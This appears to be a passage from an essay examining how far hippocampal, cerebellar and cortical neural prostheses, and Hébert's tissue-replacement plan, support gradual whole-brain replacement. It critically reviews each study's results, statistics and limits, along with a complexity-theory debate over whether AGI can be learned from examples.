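Two seconds contain 1,000 steps, so each CA3 neuron would need about 1,000 numbers for k₁ and half a million for k₂. Nobody could estimate that many from a session of about 100 trials. Song and colleagues instead build each function from a few standard curves. With three curves, for example, each CA3 neuron needs only three numbers for single spikes and six for pairs. Their fitting method also drops inputs that contribute too little to the prediction.

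The result approximates the rule F that an exact substitute would have to follow. It leaves out interactions between spikes from different CA3 neurons, although interactions between different inputs made Beniaguev's simulated neuron hard to copy. The numbers also stay fixed after the team fits them, so the model doesn't learn.

Song and colleagues tested the model on recordings from two rats. In each trial, a lever appeared on the left or right, the rat pressed it, and after a delay it had to press the opposite lever. The team recorded 26 CA3 neurons and 19 CA1 neurons in one rat, and 43 and 17 in the other. They then used a separate program to identify which lever the rat had pressed first from four seconds of CA1 spikes. The program was right 100% and 91.3% of the time with the real spikes, and 91% and 87.5% with the spikes the model predicted.

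The model therefore preserved most of the information about the lever. But that information was only one bit, left or right, and the CA3 spikes alone were enough to identify the lever every time in both rats, so the model only had to avoid losing it. The test also used recorded data, without stimulating the rats.

### Rats and monkeys on drugs

Berger and colleagues had already published a test with stimulation in 2011, using the same lever task. *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, a later study from the same programme, reports that delays in this task range from 1 to 30 seconds. Cutsuridis reports that rats with a disrupted connection between CA3 and CA1 chose correctly in over 90% of trials with the prosthesis and in under 50% without it. Guessing between the two levers would be correct 50% of the time.

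Berger's team used a drug to block transmission between CA3 and CA1 but left the tissue in place, although Cutsuridis calls the connection "chemically lesioned". The prosthesis needed living CA1 neurons because it worked by stimulating them. The experiment is still impressive evidence that a predicted pattern can carry a usable memory across a disrupted connection. It doesn't show how a rat would manage if the prosthesis were its only link between CA3 and CA1, because the drug may have left some of the original signal intact.

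The stimulation also improved memory in rats whose hippocampus was working normally, an effect that Hampson, Song and colleagues investigated further in *A Nonlinear Model for Hippocampal Cognitive Prosthesis* (2012). This is promising for patients but complicates the replacement argument a little, because an exact substitute would leave a healthy animal's performance unchanged. The improvement suggests that the pulses were strengthening a memory signal as well as, or instead of, performing the connection's normal function.

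Cutsuridis adds that the researchers tested the device on a single task in well-trained animals. The model therefore reproduced a mapping that the rats' brains had already learned, and it could not improve with experience. He mentions a later version with a simple learning rule, but he considers the rule far too crude to capture how real synapses change.

The group then tested monkeys, which had to remember a picture and pick it out after a delay. *Distributed encoding of spatial and object categories in primate hippocampal microcircuits* reports that the group had applied MIMO models to the hippocampus and to the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in decisions, and that MIMO stimulation improved performance and restored it after disruption. In the prefrontal experiment, a dose of cocaine caused the disruption, so the tissue was again drugged rather than destroyed.

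### Epilepsy patients

Hampson, Song and colleagues reported the first human test in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018) and described it as a proof of concept. The eight participants already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could find where their seizures began. Nobody had removed or drugged the connection between CA3 and CA1.

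In the memory task, a patient touched a picture on a screen and, after a short delay, picked it out from several others. At least 15 minutes later, the patient saw some pictures from the task mixed with new ones and rated how familiar each looked. The researchers stimulated CA1 only while the patient was first looking at a picture. For comparison, they gave no stimulation in some trials and used random patterns in others.

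Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reported an improvement of 35 to 37 percent over baseline. This is probably a relative change rather than a rise in percentage points. A larger study from the same programme calculates its gains as relative changes and describes a 36% gain in one group, from 66.0% to 89.7% correct, as consistent with the 2018 result.

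That larger study, *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022), covers 25 patients from the same pool, some with a history of head injuries as well as epilepsy. The team tested the MIMO model and a simpler method that uses one fixed pattern for each category of picture. As controls, they used random patterns for MIMO and patterns from the wrong category for the simpler method. The table shows the percentage of correct trials in the later recognition test.

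| Method and patients | No stimulation | Intended pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMO, impaired memory (5 patients) | 54.9% | 73.1% | 40.3% |
| MIMO, normal memory (6 patients) | 77.1% | 88.2% | 73.3% |
| Fixed patterns, impaired memory (9 patients) | 65.2% | 77.8% | 63.7% |
| Fixed patterns, normal memory (10 patients) | 71.4% | 80.9% | 73.9% |

The drop with random pulses suggests that the MIMO patterns didn't help merely by making the hippocampus more active. The right measure of the benefit is the comparison with no stimulation, because comparing MIMO with a harmful random pattern would exaggerate it.

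Not everyone benefited. Four patients with a serious head injury but normal memory scored 84.9% without stimulation and 84.6% with the intended patterns, while three patients with both a serious head injury and impaired memory improved from 51.5% to 75.1%. Across the whole study, memory status had a statistically significant effect on performance, but injury status by itself did not.

These numbers need some caution because many of the groups contain only two or three people, and the patient counts don't agree. The participant list shows 13 people who received MIMO stimulation and 15 who received fixed patterns, but the results tables list 11 and 19. The team also left out every trial with a picture of a building, after a preliminary analysis showed that the fixed patterns always made performance worse in that category. Leaving out those trials makes the average result for fixed patterns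 look better. The MIMO method doesn't use categories, so this problem doesn't affect its results.

A more basic limitation is that the device did not replace the CA3 neurons it modelled. It gave CA1 a second source of input, while the patients' own CA3 neurons stayed connected to CA1 and kept working throughout, even if the patients' memories were weak.

### Playing back a category

Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested the fixed-pattern method more fully in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, which shares most of its title with the 2018 paper. The team first recorded from the hippocampus of 14 epilepsy patients while each did about 150 trials with pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. A program called a memory decoding model found the firing that tended to accompany each of these five categories and removed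 whatever the categories had in common. This left a four-second pattern of pulses for each category and each patient. In a later session, the stimulator could play a patient's own pattern for plants, for example, when a picture of a plant appeared.

The MIMO model calculates a new pattern on every trial from what CA3 is doing at the time, and needs no information about the picture. The fixed pattern depends on the experimenter's label for the picture, so it would be the same if the patient was daydreaming or looking at the pot rather than the plant. Like the simpler playback device in Zuboff's story, it isn't functionally equivalent to the connection because its output doesn't depend on the current input, though it might still make a good memory aid.

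The results were mixed. The researchers compared stimulated and unstimulated trials separately for each patient and category, which gave 67 usable combinations. Patterns from the right category significantly improved recognition in 9 of them and worsened it in 5. Judged by their overall results, three patients improved and four got worse. The abstract gives the share of combinations that changed significantly as 22.4%, but 14 out of 67 is 20.9%, the figure in the results section.

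Patterns from the wrong category improved performance in 7 combinations and worsened it in 9. If the patterns represented the idea of a plant or a tool, the right ones should help much more reliably than the wrong ones. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and Roeder and colleagues conclude that the patterns were less specific than they had intended. They suspect that pictures in different categories shared features such as colour, grass or sky.

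A typical combination had only six or seven trials with the right pattern and about eleven without stimulation. The researchers estimated the study's statistical power at about 10%, so it would usually miss a real effect. Low power also makes significant effects less trustworthy, because only unusually large differences can pass the test. If the researchers used the common 5% threshold, about three of the 67 combinations would have passed by chance.

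The best results came from six patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Five of them improved in at least one category, and improvements outnumbered declines by nine to two. This fits the 2022 finding that people with weaker memories gained more, but it is hardly independent confirmation, because 12 of the 14 patients, judging by their identification codes, had also taken part in that study.

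### Memory devices in 2025 and 2026

In a recent review, Mo and colleagues say researchers still have to establish whether the 2018 improvement holds in larger groups, with other brain targets and on other tasks. They count only eight patients tested with MIMO, which leaves out the 2022 study. In another recent review, He and colleagues regard memory prostheses as largely exploratory.

Some newer research concerns the timing of stimulation. The hippocampus has a theta rhythm of about four to eight cycles a second. In 2025, Grennan and colleagues found in rodents that the effect of fornix stimulation depended on whether the pulses arrived at a peak or a trough of this rhythm. It is unclear whether the same is true in people. If it is, a device will have to detect the rhythm and respond within roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds.

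Mo and colleagues also want future chips to update their own connection strengths and to record and stimulate through at least 16 channels at once. Flexible arrays with 16 to 32 channels have already covered the path from CA3 to CA1 in rodents, and another group has shown that the same electrode can both record and stimulate. The review is largely a specification for a device that could stay implanted for years, and no patient has received one yet.

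### A blink reflex on a chip

Matti Mintz's group at Tel Aviv University tried to replace a function of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to time and coordinate movement. Two peer-reviewed papers, *A Cerebellar Neuroprosthetic System* (Herreros, Giovannucci and colleagues, 2014) and *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis* (Hogri, Bamford and colleagues, 2015), report that a chip replaced the circuit that learns when to blink, after the anaesthetic had disabled the original. Boston University's earlier *Rat Brains Get an Upgrade* (2011) described a much broader replacement, calling the device an "artificial cerebellum" and saying that the team had anaesthetised a rat and disabled its cerebellum.

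The task is called eyeblink conditioning. An experimenter plays a tone, then blows a puff of air at the animal's eye (300 milliseconds later in the 2015 study). After many repetitions, a normal rat blinks at the tone. If the experimenter then repeatedly plays the tone without the puff, the rat gradually stops blinking at it. Damage to a small part of the cerebellum permanently prevents this learning.

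The chip monitored two groups of neurons in the brainstem, one that responds to the tone and one that responds to the puff. Whenever it detected a tone, it started an internal signal that fell steadily. It multiplied this signal by a stored weight, w, and triggered a blink when the product fell below a threshold. The chip reduced w if a puff followed the tone and increased w if the tone came alone.

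Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the signal falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 over 400 milliseconds and the threshold is 0.5. Before training, w is 1.2, so the product never falls below 0.6 and the chip doesn't blink. Once training has reduced w to 0.8, the product reaches 0.5 after 300 milliseconds, and the chip blinks exactly when the puff is due.

Further training doesn't keep making the blink earlier. The pulses that cause a blink also obscure the recording for 150 milliseconds, so the chip doesn't detect the puff and increases w again. After triggering a blink, a living cerebellum similarly blocks the puff signal.

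Herreros and colleagues showed that an anaesthetised rat connected to such a model could learn to blink and then unlearn the response. But the background activity of the recorded neurons drifted, which made the learning unstable, so the team designed a more robust model and tested it on recordings.

Hogri and colleagues connected their chip to three anaesthetised rats. The first learned blinks came on trials 53, 56 and 17. By the end of training, the rats blinked on 45.2%, 22.5% and 50% of trials. Normal rats don't blink at every tone, so the target wasn't 100%. After the puffs ended, the learned blinks stopped within 5 trials in one rat and within 17 in another. The third rat still blinked on 10% of trials in the last part of the session.

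Detecting tones and puffs was a bigger problem for the chip than memory. In the rat that learned least, the chip detected only 40% of the tones and 29% of the puffs. In the rat that kept blinking, it detected nearly one false puff a second, which also made the blinks too early. The rat with the most orderly learning had an electrode in a different place, where the puff signal was clearer, and the chip detected 93% of puffs.

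The blinks also came slightly too late to protect an eye. In two of the rats, the average blink began 313 and 342 milliseconds after the tone, just after the puff. A normal rat starts to blink 100 to 200 milliseconds before the puff, so its eye closes in time. Hogri and colleagues expected this difference because they had left out a delay that the living circuit uses to make the blink start earlier.

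The anaesthetic was a sensible choice because it prevented the rats from producing learned blinks of their own, so the team could be confident that the chip was responsible. A surgical lesion might have left some working tissue behind, or other parts of the brain might have compensated. But an unconscious rat isn't using its brain for much else, and the experiment didn't show whether the chip would work in an animal that was walking around.

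Unlike the original hippocampal model, the cerebellum chip learned a response that the rat had not already learned. Engineers could build in the learning rule because biologists understand this reflex unusually well, whereas Berger's group used a general mathematical model for a connection whose workings are still largely unclear. The chip needed only one artificial synapse to stand in for a circuit in the cerebellum, which contains more than half of a rat's neurons.

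### How many neurons, and for how long?

The devices were tiny compared with the tissue around them. In the table, a channel is an electrode site that can deliver its own sequence of pulses.

| Experiment | Recorded | Stimulated | Task and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat hippocampus model, Song and colleagues | 26 and 43 CA3 neurons in two rats | None; the model predicted 19 and 17 CA1 neurons | Remembering a lever; about 100 recorded trials per session |
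| MIMO in patients, Roeder and colleagues (2022) | CA3 neurons near the implanted electrodes | CA1, for 4 seconds per picture | Remembering pictures; at most 90 minutes per session, including the later test |
| Fixed patterns in patients, Roeder and colleagues (2024) | Hippocampal neurons beforehand, to work out the patterns | Up to 16 channels in CA1, for 4 seconds per picture | Remembering pictures for about 15 to 75 minutes |
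| Cerebellum chip, Hogri and colleagues | Two groups of neurons in the brainstem | The nucleus or nerve that controls the eyelid | Learning and unlearning a blink; one session per rat |

Nobody knows exactly how many neurons the electrodes stimulated. Each pulse spreads through the surrounding tissue and can activate many cells, so a model may predict the spikes of individual neurons more precisely than the electrodes can reproduce them. Human CA1 contains millions of neurons, so even 16 channels can control only a coarse pattern of their activity.

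The human memory experiments were also short because doctors had implanted the electrodes to monitor the patients' seizures and removed them once the monitoring was finished. By contrast, a retinal implant with 44 channels has worked stably for up to 2.7 years, and people have used it independently in daily life.

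## How far do narrow prostheses support full replacement?

Supporters of whole-brain emulation often argue from today's prostheses that engineers should eventually be able to replace every part of the brain. Devices already do the work of a few parts, they say, and nobody has found a relevant difference between those parts and the rest.

The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, has given the fullest version of this argument. In his talk *Advances toward substrate-independent minds* (2014) it has four steps:

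1. Berger's hippocampal prosthesis works in animals, and researchers extend it to human patients and to the prefrontal cortex.
2. Other teams emulate the small brains of worms and fruit flies, and build prostheses for well-mapped areas such as the retina and cerebellum.
3. New wireless interfaces, each about the size of a cell, make a prosthesis of any part possible, including parts that hold personal memories.
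4. Surgeons replace the whole brain, circuit by circuit or cell by cell.

In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, Koene explained that the steps are connected by a method engineers call *system identification*. You can draw a box around any piece of brain, decide which signals matter, record its inputs and outputs, and look for a function that links them. Koene regards Berger's model as a small-scale proof of principle, and he thinks the way to apply the method to a whole brain is to divide the brain into manageable pieces.

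This argument is better than counting successful devices because the method is general, as Berger's group didn't need a theory of memory to predict spikes in CA1. But step 3 assumes that the main obstacle to replacing other parts is the lack of a good enough interface, and the existing devices differ from a full replacement in several other ways.

Koene's predicted dates give a rough check on his optimism. In 2014 he expected human trials of the hippocampal prosthesis in two to three years, and the first report of one appeared in 2018. He also expected that within five to eight years a prosthesis would be able to collect, identify and label memories. The closest attempt so far is probably Roeder and colleagues' 2024 test of category patterns, which had mixed results.

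### One task is less than a region's job

The rats with Berger's prosthesis had to remember which of two levers they had pressed. A living hippocampus does far more. Its place cells, for example, fire when an animal is in a particular location. Engram's *A Gentle Introduction to Neural Prostheses* reports that the philosopher Walter Glannon questions whether a prosthesis could preserve place cells' function, the links between emotions and remembered events, or the way people attach meaning to some memories and not others.

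Sim Bamford, an engineer who worked on the cerebellum chip, is just as cautious. In *A Framework for Approaches to Transfer of a Mind's Substrate* (2012), he writes that the hippocampal and cerebellar devices are equivalent to the original tissue only within a limited experimental setting. He thinks freely behaving animals with these devices would very likely show some change.

A narrow test is easier to pass because fewer of the tissue's properties affect the result. For this reason, Cao is more hopeful in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* about duplicating specific capacities than whole mental lives. If dopamine doesn't affect a rat's performance on the lever task, a device that ignores dopamine can score perfectly. The same device might fail when the rat is hungry, frightened or looking for a mate.

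One reply is that a replacement doesn't have to preserve everything. Koene suggested in *Scope and Resolution in Neural Prosthetics* (2006) that people could choose a set of functions they consider desirable or healthy, although he saw that this choice raises ethical problems. For AGI, the set would only need to cover the intellectual work of a typical human, so a substitute hippocampus could presumably lose some of the emotion attached to memories. But nobody can yet list the hippocampal functions this work depends on, or tell which ones a device may safely omit.

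### Engineers start with the easy parts

Bamford also points out that both teams chose their regions strategically. Biologists understand the hippocampus and cerebellum relatively well, and signals pass through them in a clear direction, so engineers know where to record and stimulate. The cortex has much more complex connections. Cochlear and retinal implants are even easier than hippocampal and cerebellar prostheses because they sit at the edge of the nervous system.

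Engineers have sensibly picked the parts they thought they could replace, which weakens the inference from some parts to all parts. If you drew ten balls at random from a bag and they were all red, you'd have good reason to expect more red ones, but you'd learn very little about the rest if you had looked inside and picked out ten red balls. The engineers' success is good evidence about similar parts, but much weaker evidence about parts they avoided because they looked too difficult.

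Koene acknowledges part of this problem. He told Muehlhauser that researchers should test whether they can divide a piece of tissue into small subsystems, model each one, and reconstruct what the whole piece does. He warned that the result would be hard to check for an arbitrary piece of tissue, and suggested starting with something like the retina or a very small animal.

Starting with the easy parts doesn't show that the hard ones are impossible to replace. Berger's group has also moved beyond the hippocampus to the prefrontal cortex in monkeys, which is a much harder place to work. One success there, on one task, is stronger evidence for full replacement than another improved cochlear implant would be.

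### A device can help without replacing anything

In 2013 Guggenmos and colleagues tested a device in rats with damage to the part of the cortex that controls the forelimb. It detected spikes in one surviving area, the rostral forelimb area, and responded by stimulating another, the somatosensory cortex. Gizmodo reported that the treated rats retrieved a food pellet nearly 70% of the time, as often as uninjured rats, while untreated rats did so about 25% of the time.

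*Restoration of Function After Brain Damage Using a Neural Prosthesis*, published by Carboncopies, the foundation that Koene set up to promote whole-brain emulation, describes the experiment as a proof of concept. It treats the basic technology as proven, though still several years from use in people.

But the researchers also gave some rats a device that ignored the brain's signals and sent pulses at random times, at the same average rate. These rats succeeded 50% of the time, about 25 percentage points more than untreated rats. The rats whose device responded to spikes gained about 45 points. This roughly agrees with the summary by CDMRP (2014), a US military programme that funds medical research, which says the random group ultimately did about half as well and adds that it recovered more slowly.

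More than half of the eventual benefit thus came from pulses that carried no information, most likely because stimulation helped the surviving tissue to reorganise. The team hoped that doctors could one day remove the device once the brain had rebuilt enough connections. If they could do so without loss of function, the device would not have been doing the missing tissue's job.

In his slides, Koene praises Berger's prosthesis because it "works better than the original". But, as with the improvement in healthy rats, enhancing working tissue doesn't show how well the device could replace missing tissue.

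Prediction tests avoid this problem because they involve no stimulation, but their accuracy figures mean little without a baseline. USC Today's *Brain prosthesis aims to provide breakthrough for people struggling with memory loss* reported that the hippocampal model predicted how signals would change between two regions with about 90% accuracy in nine patients. A neuron that fires five times a second is silent in 99% of the model's two-millisecond steps, so a model that never predicted a spike would be 99% accurate if accuracy were simply the share of steps predicted correctly.

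### Who does the learning?

A cochlear implant doesn't sound like normal hearing at first. LIMSWiki's *Hippocampal prosthesis* notes that people with cochlear or retinal implants eventually learn to interpret the signals as sound or sight, and that people need considerable training to control an arm or computer with their brain signals. In each case a living brain makes up for some of the device's faults.

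Koene makes the same distinction in his slides. With a low-resolution interface, the brain does the "heavy lifting", whereas a high-resolution one requires engineers to build a device that works with the signals the brain's circuits already use. Nearly all the devices people use in daily life have low-resolution interfaces, but full replacement would need high-resolution ones.

The brain's ability to compensate also has limits. The Society for Neuroscience's *Inside Neuroscience* describes an experiment in which researchers changed how an interface translated brain activity into cursor movement. The subject regained control after some changes but not after the more difficult ones, even with further practice.

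A simple model shows why this matters more as replacement proceeds. Suppose surgeons have replaced a share p of the brain. Each unit of artificial brain creates an amount m of mismatch that something has to correct by learning, and each unit of living brain can correct an amount c. The patient copes as long as

pm ≤ (1 − p)c

which means that p can rise no higher than c/(c + m). If living tissue can correct nine times as much mismatch as the same amount of artificial tissue creates, the patient copes until 90% of the brain is artificial. The first nine operations out of ten would look like complete successes, and the last one would fail. Someone who judged the project by its record after nine would be badly misled.

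The real limit would probably come sooner in some parts of the brain, because only some of the living tissue can help with any given fault. If a substitute for part of the visual system sends slightly wrong signals, the areas that receive them have to adjust, and spare capacity elsewhere may not help.

The prospects improve if the artificial parts learn too. If each unit of artificial brain can correct an amount a, the condition becomes

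pm ≤ (1 − p)c + pa

When p reaches 1, no living tissue is left and the condition becomes m ≤ a, so the artificial parts must be able to correct all of their own mismatch. An exact functional equivalent meets this condition because it creates no mismatch. The devices built so far are far from exact, and most of them don't learn. The cerebellum chip did learn, but only one response.

A device that can learn may be able to form new memories, but it is unclear how it could acquire the ones a particular person already has. Bamford considers this perhaps the largest problem of all. Berger's team took a step towards solving it by fitting their model to the way each animal's own connection behaved. But they did so for only one task, and Bamford says it was not yet clear whether the model had captured anything specific to the individual.

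### What a brain can lose

People sometimes keep their abilities after losing large amounts of brain tissue, even without a device to replace it. Hébert (2022), in *Could an old brain be made young again*, describes cases in which a benign tumour destroyed a language area over several years and the patient never lost the ability to speak. Another patient, a man in his seventies, had a tumour the size of an orange across both frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it, and his personality, planning, decision-making and attention showed no change. A stroke that destroyed the same tissue in minutes would probably have been devastating.

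The neuroscientist Jean Hébert concludes that the functions had moved to other areas of the cortex while the tumours grew. That is reasonable, but other tissue may also have shared some of these functions from the start, and a patient can lose abilities or memories that nobody tests.

Children can recover from even larger losses. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire cerebral hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy. Most of these children can walk afterwards and many can talk, though they usually have a weak hand on the opposite side and lose half of their field of view. A few people are born with no cerebellum, which normally contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons. They tend to walk and talk late and often have poor coordination and slurred speech, but some live fairly independently as adults. Adults who suddenly lose much of either structure generally do much worse, so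 these cases are mainly evidence about brains that develop around a gap or lose tissue early.

This evidence is partly encouraging for the replacement argument. A brain that tolerates such losses should also tolerate some imperfect parts, and an artificial brain may not need all the original's parts. If people without a cerebellum can still do a typical range of intellectual work, an engineer who wanted only that ability might be able to omit the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. The remaining parts would then have to come from a brain that had adapted to the loss, or learn to work like one.

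The same evidence makes a successful implant harder to interpret. If patients can speak after a tumour destroys a language area, even without a replacement, an artificial language area may contribute little to the speech of a patient who has one. Researchers would need to know how well similar patients speak without the implant.

Koene also told Muehlhauser that because some functions, though not all, can move to a different piece of brain after damage, there is some evidence that the mind's functions are distinct from the tissue that performs them. These functions have only ever moved from one piece of living cortex to another, so the evidence shows that they aren't tied to one place, but not that they could move to another material.

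### Young tissue in an old brain

Hébert wants to use this ability to reverse ageing by replacing the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, a little at a time with young tissue grown from the patient's own cells. Surgeons would first gradually silence a small area of old tissue, so that other areas took over its functions as they do around a slow-growing tumour. They could do this by making the cells sensitive to light and switching them off with a slowly widening laser beam. They would then replace the silenced tissue with immature tissue, which would mature, connect to its surroundings and learn. Hébert thinks repeating these steps could in theory renew a whole brain in a couple of decades.

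The plan is meant to avoid Bamford's problem about old memories. The brain is supposed to move them out of the old tissue before the surgeon removes it, so nobody has to read them out. The tumour cases support this for abilities such as speech, but there is much less evidence that a brain would also move memories of particular events, such as a holiday.

Sterling's *Brain Replacement* surveys many of the animal experiments that have tested parts of the plan. In 2023 Quezada, Hébert and colleagues removed small pieces of cortex from mice and filled the gaps with a mixture of cells from mouse fetuses. Blood vessels formed, though they were sparser and less regular than normal. All the grafts sent connections to the neighbouring cortex, and most also reached the opposite hemisphere. After 13 weeks, grafts in the visual cortex showed activity consistent with that of normal tissue on the other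 side of the brain. The researchers also implanted two layers of cells, which were still separate after two weeks.

Sterling found no tests of whether these mixed-cell grafts improved the animals' behaviour. Other groups have run such tests with *organoids*, small clusters of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Wang and colleagues (2020) put human organoids into rats with motor cortex damage, and the rats' movement improved. As with the random pulses, the grafts could have done this by helping the surviving tissue. Results in larger animals are less encouraging. Kitahara and colleagues (2020) put organoids into four monkeys, and the grafts survived in only two.

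Hébert wrote in 2022 that grafts so far lacked essential cell types, were disorganised and were unlikely to work normally. He proposed a good test of whether later grafts work. Researchers would replace a brain area of known function with tissue they could temporarily switch off. If the animal lost an ability whenever the graft was off and regained it when the graft was on, the graft would be performing part of that area's function.

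The work has attracted serious interest from the US government. Fight Aging!'s *Towards Progressive Replacement of the Aging Neocortex* relays an August 2024 MIT Technology Review report that Hébert had proposed a $110 million project to ARPA-H, an agency that funds ambitious health research, to prove his ideas in monkeys and other animals. According to the report, he said the government "didn't blink" at the figure, and ARPA-H confirmed that it had hired him as a programme manager. The $110 million was the size of his proposal, not of a grant.

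If Hébert succeeds, he will have shown that a person's abilities can survive the gradual replacement of the cells that supported them. This would strongly support the practical reading of premise 3, at least for the neocortex. Sterling notes that the brainstem and other deeper structures seem less plastic, and that some of them keep the body alive, so the same method may not work there.

Replacing brain tissue with young neurons would barely support the claim that non-living parts are enough. Young neurons already have nitric oxide, dopamine receptors and everything else that Cao thinks another material would struggle to reproduce. They also learn, so they avoid the problem of having less and less living tissue. Engineers wouldn't gain a specification to copy either, because, as Hébert says, precursor cells are programmed to build a brain without our knowing how.

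### Can engineers learn a region's job from recordings?

The hardest parts of the brain to specify are probably in the *association cortex*, the large areas that combine information from the senses, memory and plans. Researchers know roughly what signals a substitute retina should send, but they have no general code that a substitute for association cortex could follow. A neuron there may respond to different things in different tasks.

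Koene answers that engineers don't need to know the code. They can record the signals that enter and leave an area and find a function that fits them, as Berger's group did in the prefrontal cortex. This may work for a few dozen neurons and one task, but whether it would work for a whole region is much less clear.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, claim to have proved that something similar is infeasible. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build an AGI by learning from examples of human behaviour. She has perfect data and can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation s with what a person did in it. She has to find a program A, below a certain length, that satisfies

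Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that count as human-like in situation s. The fraction on the right is the chance that a random guess is human-like, and ε is a small margin. For example, if 10 of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time and the program has to do only slightly better. Dr. Ingenia is also allowed to fail on some attempts. Yet according to the theorem, no method can solve this problem in a reasonable time as the situations become more complex.

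The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already believe to be intractable. You receive inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, you could run it on the examples and test the program it produced. A program that beat chance would show that the labels were predictable, and a failure to find one would suggest that they weren't. That would be a fast solution to a problem believed to be intractable, so, according to the proof, she can't have such a method.

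Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a gap in this reasoning. The proof requires a method that works on examples from any source a computer can sample efficiently, but Dr. Ingenia only needs one that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and natural images have regularities that random pixels lack. A method could exploit that structure and still fail completely on Perfect-vs-Chance.

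Guerzhoy supports this with a *reductio ad absurdum*. Nothing in the mathematics depends on the examples being human behaviour, so you could replace "AGI" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a collection of photographs, and prove that this is intractable too, although computers have done it well since 2012. You could also prove that a computer can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones. The theorem therefore shows that some rules are too hard to learn, which computer scientists already knew, but not whether human behaviour is one of them. Guerzhoy adds that he hasn't shown that human behaviour can be learned.

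This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a proof about AGI, and it applies equally to brain regions. If the situations are the spikes that enter a region and the behaviours are the spikes that leave it, the theorem doesn't rule out a good model, because the rule relating them isn't arbitrary. Koene argues that brains make their activity predictable by sending bursts of spikes and by using groups of neurons that carry the same information. This gives some reason to expect a region's rule to be easier to learn than the worst case.

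The theorem is still a reason not to take the black box too literally. An engineer who assumes nothing about what is inside the box can't count on finding the rule, however good the recordings are. Guerzhoy stresses the importance of a method's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to favour some kinds of rule over others. The first networks to do well on ImageNet had a design suited to images. For a brain region, a suitable bias might come from its wiring and cell types. Koene's own plan uses a map of the brain's structure to divide it into smaller circuits before fitting each one.

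A region can also have too many interactions to fit in practice, even when the problem is tractable in theory. With three standard curves, the hippocampal model needs only nine numbers for each input neuron, but it leaves out interactions between different inputs. Including them would take nine more numbers for each pair of inputs. With 43 inputs there are 903 pairs, and so 8,127 more numbers for each output neuron. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs and about 4.5 million more numbers. Interactions among three or more inputs would add many more. Engineers could discard most of these interactions if they knew which ones mattered, but they could not learn that from a session of about 100 trials.

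Even a model that fit the recordings perfectly would be reliable only in the conditions they covered. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to succeed in situations from the same source as her examples. A model fitted to recordings of a rat pressing levers has a similar advantage while the rat keeps pressing levers, but loses it when the rat enters a maze. To cover a human life, engineers would have to record a great variety of situations or understand the circuit well enough to predict its behavior in new ones.

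### How strong is the support?

Existing prostheses strongly support the modest claim that living neurons can use signals from an artificial device. They moderately support the claim that engineers can copy some of what a well-studied connection does by fitting a model to recordings. The evidence that this approach would work for every region is weak, because it comes from easy regions, narrow tasks and largely intact brains. The prostheses provide very little evidence about replacing most of a brain, since nobody has yet tried to make even two neighbouring artificial regions work together.

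A much better test would begin with a healthy adult animal. Researchers would record the signals entering and leaving a brain region for months, in many situations, and then remove all of that region from both sides of the brain. The replacement device would have to send its output directly to the areas the region used to supply, without relying on surviving neurons inside the region as Berger's device did.

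The animal would then face many tasks that neither it nor the device had trained on. Some animals would have the same surgery but no device, to show how much the brain recovers by itself. Others would get random pulses at the same average rate, to measure the benefit of stimulation alone. The results from the first few hours would be especially useful, because an equivalent part should work almost as soon as it is switched on, while a crude one would need the brain to adapt.

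After that, the animal would have to learn new tasks over several months. The researchers could let the device learn in some animals but not in others. If both groups did equally well, the living brain would probably be doing most of the learning. If only the animals with a learning device kept up with healthy ones, the device would be doing part of the region's job that would still be needed once the living tissue was gone. The researchers could then replace the region next to it and see whether the two devices worked together.

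## What would replacing a living human brain in place require?

A surgeon who replaced a brain while its owner was using it would need a device for every part, whether each part was a single neuron or a small circuit. Each device would have to:

1. record the part's inputs and outputs for long enough to learn how the outputs depend on the inputs;
2. deliver its own outputs to all the cells the part used to reach, and to no others;
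3. keep learning as the part would have;
4. fit into the space available without overheating the tissue around it or cutting off its blood supply;
5. last as long as the patient needs it, or be easy to swap for a new one.

Nobody can yet do all of this for even one neuron in a living person.

### From the first incision to the last cell

Moravec's surgeon works down through the brain in layers, using instruments that rest on its surface. Chalmers describes a different procedure, called *nanotransfer*, in which tiny robots enter the brain and each attaches itself to one neuron. The robot learns to imitate the neuron and finds out which cells the neuron connects to. Once the imitation is good enough, the robot takes over, perhaps leaving the neuron's receptors and outlets in place and using a radio link to a computer that does the processing. Then it moves on to another neuron. Both procedures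 need roughly the same steps, several of which are beyond existing technology.

| Step | Closest existing technology | Can anyone do it in a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cells | Surface chips and thin electrodes | Partly, but no robot can travel from neuron to neuron |
| Record all of a part's inputs and outputs | Electrodes that detect the spikes of some neurons | No |
| Write a program that imitates the part | Models of how animals' visual neurons respond to pictures | No, and the animal models don't learn |
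| Override the part, as Moravec's button does | Electrical pulses, or light in genetically modified animals | No, because pulses also affect neighbouring cells |
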